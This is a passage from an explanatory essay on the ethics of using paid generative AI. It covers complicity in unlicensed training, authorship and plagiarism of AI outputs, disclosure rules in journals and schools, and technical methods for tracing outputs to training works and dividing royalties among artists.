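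Their argument is convincing about chickens because good evidence shows that farms respond to large changes in demand. There is much less evidence that AI companies change how they train their models when subscribers leave. Suno and Udio made deals with record companies after those companies sued them. A company that lost subscribers might spend less on training, but it might also spend less on licences. Unless a customer says why she cancelled, the company also can't tell whether she left out of concern for artists or because of the price.

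*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a philosopher's blog post, suggests asking how many people would have to change their behaviour before it made a difference. If only 3,000 people are likely to cancel on behalf of artists, and the provider would ignore them all, then the group has as little reason to cancel as each of its members, at least as far as consequences go. If 50,000 might join in, it makes sense to organise them.

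Budolfson also thinks slack casts doubt on the charge of complicity, since a shopper who doesn't affect a farm's income isn't supporting the farm. This argument is less persuasive for subscriptions. A supermarket, a wholesaler and a processing plant may stand between the shopper and the farm, but the seller's $20 goes to the provider, perhaps minus a payment fee. She may therefore reward the provider even if she has no effect on how it trains its models.

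### If nearly every business steals

A philosopher who writes *Dungeons & Dragons* adventures and illustrates them with AI images discussed his own case on his blog in August 2026. He grants for the sake of argument that training on images without permission is theft, and holds that it is wrong to knowingly do business with a company that steals. He therefore concludes that he is acting wrongly.

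He then applies the principle to everyone else. He cites an estimate that American employers steal about $8 billion a year from 2.4 million workers in ten states by paying them less than the minimum wage. The bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without its customers' permission. If dealing with thieves is wrong, hardly anyone can shop or use a bank without doing wrong. He says his critics are right to criticise him, and he doesn't offer this as an excuse. People can still refuse to deal with particular companies, as he does with Wells Fargo, but he thinks the larger fault lies in an economic system that lets companies steal.

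de Fine Licht (2025), in *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, starts from a similar observation and draws the opposite conclusion. He considers whether universities should ban or heavily restrict students' use of AI because of the harm AI companies do to workers and the environment, and says similar reasoning applies to the scraping of data. The same argument would require universities to give up computers, since mining the materials for them also involves exploitation. He treats this as a reason to reject the argument. He recommends that universities use their position as customers, and as a source of future employees, to press companies together for better conduct.

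Both of them treat tainted purchases too much alike. A supermarket that underpays its cashiers wrongs them, but a shopper with no other shop nearby has little choice about buying food there. The blogger could illustrate his adventures another way, and the wrong he concedes went into making the pictures he uses. Lepora and Goodin's formula accounts for how voluntary a contribution is and how close it comes to the wrong. The blogger is right that his use is hard to excuse, but that doesn't mean his groceries are equally so. Someone can therefore consistently object to an image generator and still buy a laptop.

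### Bowman's case against paying

In *Against Vibes Part 2*, Bowman (2026), who runs a research lab at the University of British Columbia, holds that people must not cause harm they can reasonably foresee, however small, and that no amount of pleasure can outweigh it. He rejects the copyright argument because he doubts that training has harmed publishers economically and thinks copyright itself does considerable harm. The only argument he accepts is that the AI industry takes power from workers and gives it to the owners of capital, and that people should not help it do so.

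Bowman doesn't think a subscription gives the industry power. He argues that investors and lenders keep it going and that most subscriptions appear to lose money, so a worldwide boycott might even help the companies. He considers uncritical use and reporting more harmful than subscribing because they support the industry's claims. He still refuses to pay, apart from $10 spent on experiments, because he thinks a boycott can start conversations and change minds. He uses some commercial models through free university access and notes with some satisfaction that this costs the companies money.

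His claim about investors offers paying users only limited reassurance. Investors fund a company partly because they expect customers to pay it later, and subscriber growth is evidence that they will. A subscription sold at a loss can therefore still help the company raise money. Bowman later accepted a similar point about free use, writing in an addendum that there is "a pretty compelling argument" that usage figures may encourage further investment, which would make even unpaid use objectionable.

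### What a user should do

Someone who accepts Kutz's principle should stop taking part in the wrong even if it will continue without her. This clearly applies to the hobbyist who shares an add-on that imitates the illustrator. For an ordinary subscriber, the case for abstaining depends more on whether she rewards the company, which she could stop doing by cancelling her plan. If she switched to the free version, she would still benefit, and Bowman's worry about usage figures might still apply. Bowman doesn't object to models that run on a person's own computer, since his concern is the industry's power. An illustrator whose drawings went into such a model without his consent might object.

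Choosing a licensed model answers all three charges and lets the seller keep making prints. If she can find one that draws a decent fox at a similar price, she has little excuse for staying with a provider she believes has wronged artists. If the only licensed model is much worse or costs far more than she can afford, her reason to switch is weaker, because her subscription does so little harm. Telling the old provider why she left takes little effort and makes her cancellation more useful.

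She should also avoid asking for imitations of named living artists when the result would replace work they sell. The no-difference objection doesn't apply here. If the café owner would otherwise have hired the illustrator, her decision alone costs him $300, with no threshold to cross. Artists who have died can't lose commissions, and artists who have invited imitations have no grounds to complain about them.

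Duties based on benefit are more a reason to pay than to abstain. The café owner could send the illustrator the $40 she gained after paying for her subscription, or the full $60 if she doesn't think he should bear that cost. Paying him would not give her his permission, and he might prefer that she take his fox off the menu. If she can afford his fee, she could hire him to draw the next one.

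## Whether a buyer may take credit for an output

If the café owner pays the illustrator to draw her next fox, it would still be dishonest to tell customers that she drew it herself. Similarly, paying for an AI service doesn't make it honest for a user to claim that she made the output, and she may be making that claim when she puts her name to it.

TechRadar's *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI* reports a survey of 7,200 adults by Use.AI, a company that sells AI services. Sixty-nine per cent thought people could present AI material as their own work if they had written the prompt and approved the final version. Yet 54 per cent wanted AI-based work clearly marked, so at least 23 per cent held both opinions.

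### Credit, ownership, responsibility and thanks

Credit is recognition for having made something, so it differs from thanks, ownership and responsibility. A novelist may thank her sister for lending her a cottage to write in, but the sister hasn't written any of the book. In *Owning what one did not make*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a manager who is responsible for sending an email she approved, although her secretary wrote it.

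People can also deserve credit for different parts of the same thing. An architect deserves credit for designing a house even if she built none of it, and a carpenter deserves credit for the staircase. Hong and colleagues therefore compare what a person did with the role she claims. Someone who chose a generated picture and retouched it may have a good claim to be its editor but not its sole creator.

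### The two wrongs in plagiarism

Plagiarism means presenting someone else's work as one's own. It can wrong the person who did the work, who loses recognition, and the audience, who come to believe something false. A student who copies a stranger's blog post wrongs both, but plagiarism can wrong one without the other.

Suppose a woman commissions a portrait of her dog, and the painter signs it. If she paints over his signature and tells dinner guests that the picture is her own work, she wrongs him and deceives them. If he had agreed to this for an extra $500, he would have no complaint. Her guests still would, because they agreed to nothing and one of them might ask her for a painting because he believes her.

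A retired footballer pays a ghostwriter $40,000 to turn thirty hours of interviews into a memoir with only the footballer's name on the cover. The ghostwriter accepts these terms. Whether readers have a complaint depends on what they think the name means. Most readers probably suspect that he had help, and they want his life story more than his prose. But if he accepted a literary prize for the prose, he would be taking credit for the ghostwriter's work.

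A student buys an essay for $150 from a graduate who is happy to stay anonymous. The teacher set the essay to find out what the student could do, and universities and employers will rely on the grade. The graduate can give up his own claim to credit, but he can't excuse the student from being honest with the teacher and with those who rely on the grade.

Finally, a man subscribes to a chatbot for $20, has it write a crime novel and publishes the book under his own name. Leaving the chatbot off the cover doesn't harm its career, because it has none. His readers may have the same complaint as the dinner guests. The footballer paid the person who wrote his book, but this man paid a company, and the novelists whose books trained the model never agreed to go unnamed.

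*Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that a buyer who publishes a chatbot's novel couldn't credit the writers who influenced it even if he wanted to, because he can't tell which books those influences came from. How much this matters depends on how much the novel takes from any one writer. Human novelists don't list everything they have read, and nobody calls that plagiarism. If the chatbot repeated a page of a particular thriller, its author could complain of plagiarism, even though the buyer didn't know he was copying. If a million books each contributed a little, their authors would have a stronger complaint about consent and payment than about credit.

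*Not All Authors Are Equal* (Brake, Lee and Friedman, 2026) tested how people weigh these wrongs in five experiments with 1,705 participants in the United States. Participants judged Emma, a fictional poet who submits a poem as her own although she didn't write it. In the first experiment, she got the poem from a friend, from ChatGPT or from a little-known blog. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant extremely immoral, participants rated copying from the blog at 6.18 and rated the other two almost the same, with ChatGPT at 5.67 and the friend at 5.65.

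The fourth experiment varied whether Emma had permission. The average was 5.88 when the friend asked her not to share the poem and 4.04 when the friend told her to use it however she liked. The corresponding averages for ChatGPT were 4.91 and 4.53, too close to count as a real difference. So a human source's consent removed some of the blame, but far from all of it.

Brake and colleagues think Emma's unearned reward explains much of the remaining blame. In their last experiment, a private foundation paid every good entrant and announced no winners, so Emma beat no rivals and misled no readers. Participants still rated her at 3.96 when her friend had agreed and 5.33 when ChatGPT had. However, the researchers concede that the foundation's staff believed she had written the poem, so she still deceived them. Some participants may also have disliked her using ChatGPT at all.

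### The user, nobody, or both together

If the user is the author of an output, she deceives nobody by signing it. The people in the Use.AI survey set a low standard for authorship, asking only for a prompt and approval. The woman who commissioned the dog portrait met that standard by saying what she wanted and approving the result, but she didn't paint it. Even if nobody has a better claim to an AI output, as the painter had to the portrait, that doesn't make the user its maker. Similarly, a man who finds a piece of driftwood shaped like a fox didn't carve it, even though nobody else did.

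Under other accounts, a user must do more to deserve credit. Klenk cites work by Hurshman and colleagues that compares the user to the senior author of an academic paper, who can be an author without writing it. A good senior author helps to choose the question, criticises drafts and sends them back. By that standard, a user who plans a novel and demands changes chapter by chapter has a reasonable claim to credit even if the chatbot wrote every sentence, but someone who only approves the finished text does not.

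Klenk also cites two philosophers, Irmak and Nawar, for the view that outputs are works without authors. This view fits the one-line request well, because the user contributes little more than the man who picks up the driftwood. Choosing the best of forty results doesn't strengthen her claim much, since the man could also have searched the beach for a better piece. The view is less convincing when a user has spent a month changing the plot. If she rewrites a chapter herself, she is surely the author of that chapter, whether or not the rest has an author.

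A third possibility is that the user and the system are co-authors. Klenk classifies Hurshman and colleagues' proposal this way. This view demands the least of the user, because even a good prompt might earn her a small share of the authorship. But many philosophers deny that a chatbot can be an author because, they argue, it has no intentions or understanding. Klenk sees a tension in denying it authorship while giving it another role that people normally reserve for humans. If a chatbot lacks the intentions and understanding an author needs, it still lacks them when it works with a person.

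The co-author view does recognise that the system may have done much of the work. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), an essay on AI detectors that a mathematical scientist wrote with help from GPT-5.6 Pro, also recognises this but separates contribution from authorship. On its account, a system can supply wording, structure and even ideas without becoming an author, but the user has to say what the system contributed, or readers will assume that she did it all.

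### Authors as people who can answer for the work

Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, argues that a work's author must be a human being who can defend it, respond to challenges, and revise or withdraw it. Writing the first prompt isn't enough for this, and neither is making the final choice. Instead, the person's own reasons have to shape how the work develops. Cao sets four conditions:

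- Her reasons can form and change as she works.
- She considers those changes and accepts or rejects them, and doesn't just drift towards whatever the system offers.
- Her reasons affect what happens next in the work.
- She can reject the system's direction and start one that it never suggested.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a crime story, and it makes the gardener the murderer. After reading the draft, she finds that she cares more about his guilt than about the mystery. She reveals the murderer on the first page, cuts the detective and has the chatbot write new chapters, rejecting several that make him too sympathetic. She meets all four conditions without having written a chapter herself. The man who asked for a crime novel, pressed "regenerate" ten times and published the tenth version does not meet them. He can apologise and pay damages if the book libels somebody, but if a reader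 asks why the gardener did it, he can only guess from the text.

A publisher can also apologise and pay damages, so being able to do those things doesn't make someone an author. An author must also be able to give reasons for what is in the work. Cao counts judgements that the creator can't put into words, so a poet who can't explain their best lines can still meet this condition. Cao accepts that meeting the four conditions may not be enough for authorship.

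*When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) applies a similar test to research. An author must be able to understand, justify and defend each claim in her part of a paper without relying on the fact that a model produced it. She can still do this if a model corrects her grammar. If the model also decides which studies count as evidence, it shapes her conclusions, so she has to check its choices well enough to defend them herself. She doesn't need to be able to do the model's work from scratch.

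The philosopher Neil Levy objects to excluding AI on such grounds. In some fields so many people contribute to a paper that none can answer for all of it, yet they all count as authors. Mirończuk replies that each contributor need only answer for her own part, and that a model can't do even that, because it cannot understand or defend a claim. That reason looks weaker now that chatbots can produce a good defence of a claim on request. Mirończuk also gives a better reason, which is that a model isn't the kind of thing that can bear responsibility. If the paper turns out to be wrong, somebody has to correct it and accept the consequences.

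### People who sign what they don't feel is theirs

Users often put their names to text they don't regard as their own. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, first showed this in July 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Thirty people each produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, edited an AI draft of another, chose a third from three AI versions and took the fourth from the AI unchanged. They then posted the cards online and filled in the author's name. For the three AI cards, most said the text belonged more to the AI than to them, but only six or seven people named the AI as an author of any one card.

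In December 2022 the researchers gave 96 other people two AI-written postcards each, but said that a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written one of them. Participants picked authors from a list, and 79 credited the human ghostwriter while 71 credited the AI. People credited the AI much more often than in the first experiment, probably partly because the list reminded them that they could. Some people in the first experiment may therefore have left the AI out because they were given only an empty box to fill in, rather than because they wanted to deceive anyone. The holiday was also imaginary, so people had little reason to care about credit.

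Two more recent studies examine when people feel that AI-assisted work is theirs. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), AI help lowered writers' feeling of ownership by about a point on the researchers' scale, and personalising the help restored less than half of that. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one AI-assisted task that felt like their own work and one that didn't. They received 52 complete responses in August 2026, mostly from well-educated people who use AI heavily. Respondents tended to feel that work was theirs if they had led or rewritten it, but not if they had only approved it. One said of a task that didn't feel like their own, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge."

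Respondents could feel strong ownership of work without having the skill to do it alone. Only 42 per cent were sure they could have done the task they felt they owned without AI, compared with 63 per cent for the task they felt they didn't own. One had given up writing children's books because she couldn't illustrate them, and was delighted when AI produced the pictures she had imagined. She can fairly take credit for the story and for directing the pictures, but it would be false to tell pupils on a school visit that she drew them, however strongly she feels they are hers.

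Feelings are a poor guide to credit for other reasons too. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that users misremember which work they made with AI, so an honest person can claim too much by mistake. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) found that software can make people feel more ownership of a text by getting them to write longer prompts. Some of that feeling may be deserved, since a longer prompt can contain more of the user's own thinking, but a person can also write a long prompt without deciding anything important.

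### Less credit but no less blame

In 2023 Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued that a person who uses generative AI may deserve less credit than usual for a good output but just as much blame for a bad one. People earn credit through effort and skill, and most of both may have come from the AI. But they can deserve blame just for being careless, which is as easy with AI as without it.

*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea in the summer of 2023 with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who skimmed a blog post and published it. In different versions of the story, Robin had written the post without AI, with an ordinary chatbot, or with a chatbot trained further on Robin's own earlier writing. Some participants read that the post was helpful and rated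 Robin's credit from 0 to 100. The others read that it contained harmful disinformation and rated Robin's blame.

Using the ordinary chatbot reduced Robin's credit by about 25 points in the United States, 19 in the United Kingdom and 12 in China, compared with writing the post without AI. (A programming error made this comparison unavailable for Singapore.) Using the ordinary chatbot also raised Robin's blame by 11 points in the United Kingdom, but didn't change it significantly in the United States or China. When Robin used the personalised chatbot, the credit was not significantly lower than without AI, perhaps because participants thought Robin's earlier work had gone into the post.

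Later research supports parts of this. *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* (2025) reports two studies in which 774 people in the United Kingdom judged identical paintings. Participants gave an artist more credit if they believed the AI had been personalised to that artist, but they did not find the paintings more beautiful. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four experiments on blame with 1,801 people, the first about approving loans. When something went wrong, people held the human about 10 points out of 100 more responsible if the other team member was an AI system than if it was another person.

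The ratings seem about right for Robin, who did little to deserve credit and was careless about publishing. The asymmetry becomes unfair when a user has done a lot of work and people assume she hasn't. In The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI*, a worker named Deepak complains, "The praise goes to AI, but going through its content is our responsibility." An executive at Adidas says his engineers stopped using AI when they had to attribute its contributions, because they didn't want their best work "footnoted" as co-written by Claude.

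People who expect to lose credit unfairly have a reason to hide what they did. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) describes interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists widely used AI for drafting and translation but were reluctant to tell colleagues, who might think them lazy. Ye recommends letting people disclose AI use without automatically losing credit. That seems sensible for a journalist who checked every fact and can defend the story. The recommendation wouldn't help the man with the crime novel, because his readers would be right to give him less credit once they knew.

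### What journals, schools and competitions require

Academic journals generally don't allow AI systems as authors and hold the human authors responsible for the whole paper. Many medical journals follow criteria from an international committee of editors, under which an author must have:

1. contributed significantly to the conception of the work or the analysis of its data;
2. drafted it or critically revised it;
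3. approved the published version;
4. accepted responsibility for it.

Critical revision is enough for the second criterion, so a researcher can qualify even if a chatbot wrote the first draft. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) gives an example of a frank statement. It acknowledges that ChatGPT drafted and revised the text and that Claude models reviewed it. Bronder, the sole author, chose the research questions, made the final decisions about design and interpretation, and accepts responsibility for all the claims.

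Few researchers disclose their use of AI. Mirończuk cites a study by He and Bu which found that about 70 per cent of journals had AI policies, but only about 0.1 per cent of the articles examined since 2023 explicitly disclosed AI use. The rate rose to 0.43 per cent in early 2025. Journals can't easily check whether AI was used, because a paper by an AI system looks the same as any other when it arrives, as *AICID* (2026) notes.

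Schools, by contrast, set work to find out what a pupil can do. In the United Kingdom, the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the main exam boards, requires pupils to submit their own work and to acknowledge any use of AI. A pupil who acknowledges using AI is being honest, but she still can't earn marks for parts that don't show her own ability. For example, if she discloses that AI did the translation in her French exam, she fails the translation, even though a historian may publish an article after disclosing that AI translated her sources.

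Competitions vary most, since organisers can reward whatever they like. Allen won a Colorado State Fair category that was open to art made with digital technology, and he had entered his picture under his own name "via Midjourney". In 2023 the artist Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards with an AI-generated image, then refused the prize and said that AI images should not compete with photographs. A contest can reasonably accept a generated picture if it is meant to find the best picture rather than the best painter. If the rules don't make this clear, an entrant can ask the organisers before submitting.

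## Tracing an output to the works that shaped it

Suppose the print seller wants to put a card under the fox naming the artists whose work shaped it, and to send each a share of her revenue. No large commercial service will tell her who they are, and the little that AI companies disclose about their training data may not help. For example, according to Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026), Suno acknowledged in court filings that its training data included "essentially all music files of ..." on the open internet.

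Even a complete list would contain millions of works, and she wants the ones that mattered to this fox. A work helps cause an output if the model would have responded differently without it, whether or not anyone can see a likeness. But neither influence nor resemblance is enough to prove that somebody owes the work's maker credit, in recognition or money. A dictionary may influence every sentence a chatbot writes, but nobody expects novelists to credit their dictionaries. Influence also isn't the same as infringement. The music blog Musicologize points out that a track could score 4 per cent Billy Joel on a detector without infringing any copyright.

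### Searching the training data for a match

With text, a user could start by looking for passages of the output that also appear in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of language models with openly published training data. The tool finds the stretches of an answer that appear word for word in trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, and shows the documents that contain them. This takes 4.5 seconds on average for an answer of about 450 tokens. Nobody outside OpenAI could build the same tool for ChatGPT without its training data.

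A match shows where the model could have learned a passage. If the passage appears on three hundred websites, the tool can't show which of them influenced the model, or whether the model would have written the same words anyway. The tool also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than fifteen tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point measure of how highly each ranked the true source.

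Pictures and music have no words to match, so software has to measure likeness instead. In *AI-tribution*, Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues (2026) built a tool that shows people the training songs most similar to the music they have generated. The 26 people who tried it were very enthusiastic, though the researchers staged some of the results because the model rarely produces near-copies. The print seller might like a similar tool, but it would show her which artists' work her fox resembles, and she wanted to know whose work shaped it.

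### Removing a work and training again

To find out whether a work made a difference, researchers can take it out of the training data, train the model again and check whether the output has become less likely. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Copyright*, define the influence of a work *w* on an output *x* this way:

influence of *w* on *x* = f(*x*, model trained on everything) − f(*x*, model trained on everything except *w*)

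Here f measures how likely a model is to produce the output, usually as the logarithm of the probability. Suppose the full model has a 2 in a million chance of producing a short melody, and the model trained without one folk song has a 1 in a million chance. The folk song's influence is the difference between the two logarithms, about 0.69. A score of zero means the song made no difference, and a negative score means it made the melody less likely.

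This measures cause directly, but it requires a new training run for every work. If a run costs $1 million and the seller wants to check 10,000 drawings, checking them all costs $10 billion. Only someone with the complete training data can do it. Training also involves some chance, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models, and the effect of a single drawing can be too small to distinguish from that variation.

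### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the result of retraining without doing it. In simplified notation, the formula Deng and colleagues use is:

estimated influence of *w* on *x* = −∇f(*x*) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(*w*)

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇L(*w*) lists how the model's error on the work *w* would change if someone nudged each of its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
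- H⁻¹ corrects for the rest of the training data, which holds some weights firmly in place and leaves others free to move.
- ∇f(*x*) lists how the chance of producing the output *x* would change with each weight.
- The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in whichever direction reduces error.

Together they estimate how much more likely the output would have become if training had given the work slightly more emphasis. The illustrator's drawing gets a high score if learning from it changes the model's weights in a way that also makes the seller's fox more likely.

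The hardest part to compute is H, a table with a row and a column for every weight. For a music model with 3.3 billion weights, H would have about 11 billion billion entries. Nobody can compute that, so researchers use compressed versions, which make the estimate rougher. The calculation also requires the model's weights and training data, so a subscriber can't run it on a commercial service.

### Shapley values and the problem of near-duplicates

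Retraining has a weakness that faster computers wouldn't fix. Suppose three works shaped the fox. A and B are nearly identical drawings of a sleeping fox by two illustrators, and C is a painting of a harbour. Including A, B or both in the training data adds 6 units of value to the output, and including C adds 4, for a total of 10.

If someone removes A, B still supplies the whole 6, so A scores 0. B scores 0 for the same reason, and C scores 4. By this measure neither illustrator contributed anything, although removing both would reduce the picture's value by more than half.

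The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, avoids this. It starts with an empty collection, adds the works one at a time in every possible order, and averages what each work adds. Three works have six possible orders. A adds 6 in the three orders where it comes before B, and nothing in the other three, because B is already there. A's average is therefore 3, and so is B's. C always adds 4, so its average is 4.

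Now suppose the company sets aside $10 for the three artists. The table shows what they would get under several rules, assuming that the finished picture looks like A and B but nothing like C.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one work at a time and pay what it scores | $0 | $0 | $4 |
| The same, scaled up to pay out all $10 | $0 | $0 | $10 |
| Shapley values | $3 | $3 | $4 |
| Resemblance to the output | $5 | $5 | $0 |
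| Equal shares | $3.33 | $3.33 | $3.33 |

The harbour painter's payment ranges from nothing to the full $10 depending on the rule, although the works and the picture are the same in every row. The industry hasn't chosen between these rules. Music Business Worldwide's *What does an attribution engine actually do?* notes that there is no agreement on how to weigh similarity, causality and perceived resemblance.

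Removing one work at a time makes sense for a company that already has A and is deciding whether to pay for B. It is a poor way to reward people for past work, because when two artists' works are similar, removing either one changes little and neither artist gets much credit. Shapley values are fairer if A and B were drawn independently. But suppose B's owner copied A and uploaded the copy five times. Six identical drawings would then split the $6, with $1 going to the original illustrator and $5 to the copyist. Wührl and colleagues suggest crediting the oldest of several close matches, so that nobody profits from making copies. Under that rule, A's illustrator would get $6 and the copyist nothing.

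Shapley values also take far more computation than removing one work at a time. Ten works can be added in 3,628,800 orders, and *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (2024) concludes that the method is impractical for large numbers of contributors. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) reduces the computation by treating each copyright owner's works as a single item. This approach still requires models trained on different combinations of owners' works, which only the developer can provide.

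### Documents the system looked up and recordings the user supplied

When a chatbot looks up documents to answer a question, keeping a record of them takes little effort and doesn't require access to the training data. If the seller asks about old fishing harbours, she can use that record to find out which museum to thank.

But the citation may give the museum too much credit. The model may have learned the same facts in training, in which case the museum's page did not change the output. Wührl and colleagues ask whether a cited source should get less credit in such cases, but they do not answer the question.

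Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, take a similar approach to music. Most of them work for Neutune, a Seoul company whose generator, MixAudio, takes recordings instead of written prompts and logs which ones it used for each instrument. The log shows that a recording went in but not that it affected the result, so the researchers swapped recordings and generated the music again. On their measure of how similar an instrument sounds in two recordings, unrelated recordings score about 0.66 and matching ones about 0.92. When they replaced the recording meant to set the sound, the output's similarity to the new recording rose from 0.63 to 0.89, and its similarity to the old one fell from 0.92 to 0.64.

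MixAudio could still copy a training recording that nobody had supplied. The researchers compared 994 generated parts with the training data. Their software flagged 59, and listeners confirmed one as a clear copy of a work whose owner was missing from the log. This result is reassuring about copying, but the log still does not credit the many licensed recordings from which MixAudio learned general musical patterns.

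### Counterfactual credit attribution

A scholar either cites a book or leaves it out, without calculating what percentage of her argument it supplied. A card under a print could likewise list the works that shaped it without giving percentages. In 2024 Livni and colleagues proposed a similar rule for machines, called counterfactual credit attribution, under which a system should credit every input on which its output significantly depends.

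When the system does not credit a document, its outputs must be nearly the same as if the document had never been there. "Nearly" has a precise meaning, borrowed from research on privacy. At one fairly strict setting, if the system would give an answer 10 per cent of the time without the document, it must give that answer between about 9 and 11 per cent of the time when it has the document but doesn't credit it. A system could satisfy this rule by crediting everything, but a card with four million names would be useless to the seller, so the list must also be short.

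In *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, Cohen and Zhang prove that two obvious ways of building such a system can fail. Language models write one token at a time, so an engineer might make each step follow the rule and then combine the credits. In Cohen and Zhang's counterexample to this approach, a system writes two-word captions and has one document available. The first word is "red" 1 per cent of the time and "blue" 99 per cent of the time, with or without the document.

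- **After "blue"**, it always writes "fox". If it has the document, it credits it.
- **After "red"**, it always writes "boat" if it doesn't have the document. If it does, half the time it writes "fox" and credits the document, and half the time it writes "boat" without crediting it.

Each step follows the rule, but the complete captions break it badly, because every caption that leaves out the credit now reads "red boat", whereas without the document only one caption in a hundred would.

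An engineer might instead leave the model unchanged and add a separate program that queries it to work out whom to credit. Cohen and Zhang prove that if the program must keep the model's outputs exactly the same and avoid crediting far more than necessary, the number of queries can roughly double with each extra token. For 50 tokens, or about forty words, that is around a quadrillion queries.

Both results describe what can go wrong, and ordinary systems may do better. Cohen and Zhang leave open whether a program that changed the outputs slightly could work. They also consider only documents supplied while the system is running. Crediting the works a system was trained on for a particular output is harder, and they leave that to future research.

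### How accurate the estimates are

Deng and colleagues were optimistic about paying royalties based on influence estimates. They tested two models that generate music as notes and found that the estimates matched the results of actual retraining reasonably well. Similarity identified the few most influential pieces but matched influence poorly overall.

Four of the same researchers then worked on a less encouraging study, *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The team trained an audio model on the catalogues of 22 artists, then trained it 22 more times, leaving out a different artist each time, to measure how much each artist had actually contributed to 200 generated pieces. They compared the results with two methods of estimating influence. The methods were about equally good at ranking, but the scales of their scores differed by a factor of roughly a thousand. At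 a fixed price per point, an artist might earn $1 under one method and $1,000 under the other. A company could rescale the scores to fix this, but the methods also disagreed about whether several artists' music had helped or hurt.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated when a royalty based on such scores would be better than a fixed fee. A royalty follows an artist's contribution more closely, but noisy scores make the payments erratic, which is hard on artists with regular bills. At most one of the 22 catalogues had scores precise enough for a royalty to be better. In a second test, with a model that writes musical notes, none of the 100 artists did. Royalties could recover half of what inaccurate scores now cost artists and companies if the scores' signal-to-noise ratio were 25 to 40 times higher.

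Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain part of the problem in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*. They scored 30,000 ten-second clips for their influence on 480 generated pieces, using four music models and nine versions of the scoring methods. Some clips scored high for almost everything the models produced. This general influence accounted for 1.4 to 65 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the model and method, compared with about 0.2 per cent by chance. If a company based royalties on the raw scores, the owners of those clips would be paid for almost every output, whatever its style.

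General influence is at least partly a real effect rather than an error in the scores. Han and colleagues retrained the models without the 3,000 clips that had the most general influence. These models were worse at producing the whole set of pieces than models retrained without 3,000 random clips. The owners of the influential clips may therefore deserve payment, but a share of the licence fee for the whole model would suit them better than a royalty on each song. Owners of clips that mattered mainly to one piece have a better claim to its royalties.

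Similar doubts apply to text. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a training text can score high because it shares some incidental feature with the output. A question about where a composer was born, for instance, might turn up pages that have similar phrasing but don't state the birthplace. An essay or a story may combine facts, style and structure from many places, so there is no known correct answer to check the scores against. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports checking only four samples of text by full retraining, the most reliable test.

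Even with an accurate score, the seller might not know what to put on her card. *ARIA* (2026) points out that existing methods give each song a single number, which doesn't show whether the song influenced the melody, the rhythm or the sound of the instruments. A drawing that scored 0.8 might have contributed the fox's expression or just the colour of the water.

### What different people want from credit

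Wührl and colleagues argue that no single method could satisfy everyone, because people want attribution for different purposes. A novelist may accept training if the company pays her. An academic may let a chatbot use his articles for free but want citations, because his career depends on them. A licence fee for a whole collection can compensate the novelist without tracing outputs to her work, but it doesn't help the academic's reputation.

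When people use a chatbot to check facts, the aims of its provider, its users and journalists can conflict. The provider wants to keep the revenue, the journalists want a share of it, and the users want free answers. Journalists may also want the chatbot to quote them exactly so that it can't misrepresent them, while many users prefer a short summary.

Different kinds of material need different rules too. Nobody needs a source for the fact that grass is green, but a reader needs one for a newspaper's discovery that a minister took a bribe. A search for matching words can find a copied phrase but not a borrowed plot or style. Programmers may care more about who devised a method than about who typed a particular line of code. Scientists mostly want credit for claims, while novelists may care about a character or the shape of a story.

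Wührl and colleagues therefore propose that creators, users and companies negotiate separately for each kind of use. They would agree on what needs credit and whether a work qualifies by being similar to the output, by having causally influenced it, or simply by being in the training data. The last test is the easiest to apply if companies cooperate, since it only requires a list of the works used in training. When an output has hundreds of possible sources, Wührl and colleagues would favour those that share something rare with it, then older works, then works that use the shared element in a similar context. If there were still too many, they would choose at random.

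Negotiation suits such varied aims, but the strongest party may get most of what it wants. Wührl and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend collective bargaining. Users may find it hardest to organise, because there are many of them and they have little contact with each other.

A reasonable rule for the print seller would be to name an artist when a distinctive feature of the fox comes from that artist's work, such as a torn ear and one paw over the side of the boat. Thousands of other artists may have helped the model learn fur, water and light, and a share of the provider's fees would help them more than a credit in tiny print on her card. In practice, she can name any artist whose name or picture she put in the prompt, though some may not want their names on her print. She depends on the provider to identify any others.

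### Schemes that already pay or promise to

A few licensed music services have arrangements to pay contributors, so users can support those contributors without knowing who they are. In September 2025 the Swedish rights society STIM, which represents about 100,000 music creators, signed a licence with Songfox, a start-up that lets people generate songs. Desmarais (2025) reported that software called Sureel would trace each output to the human works that shaped it.

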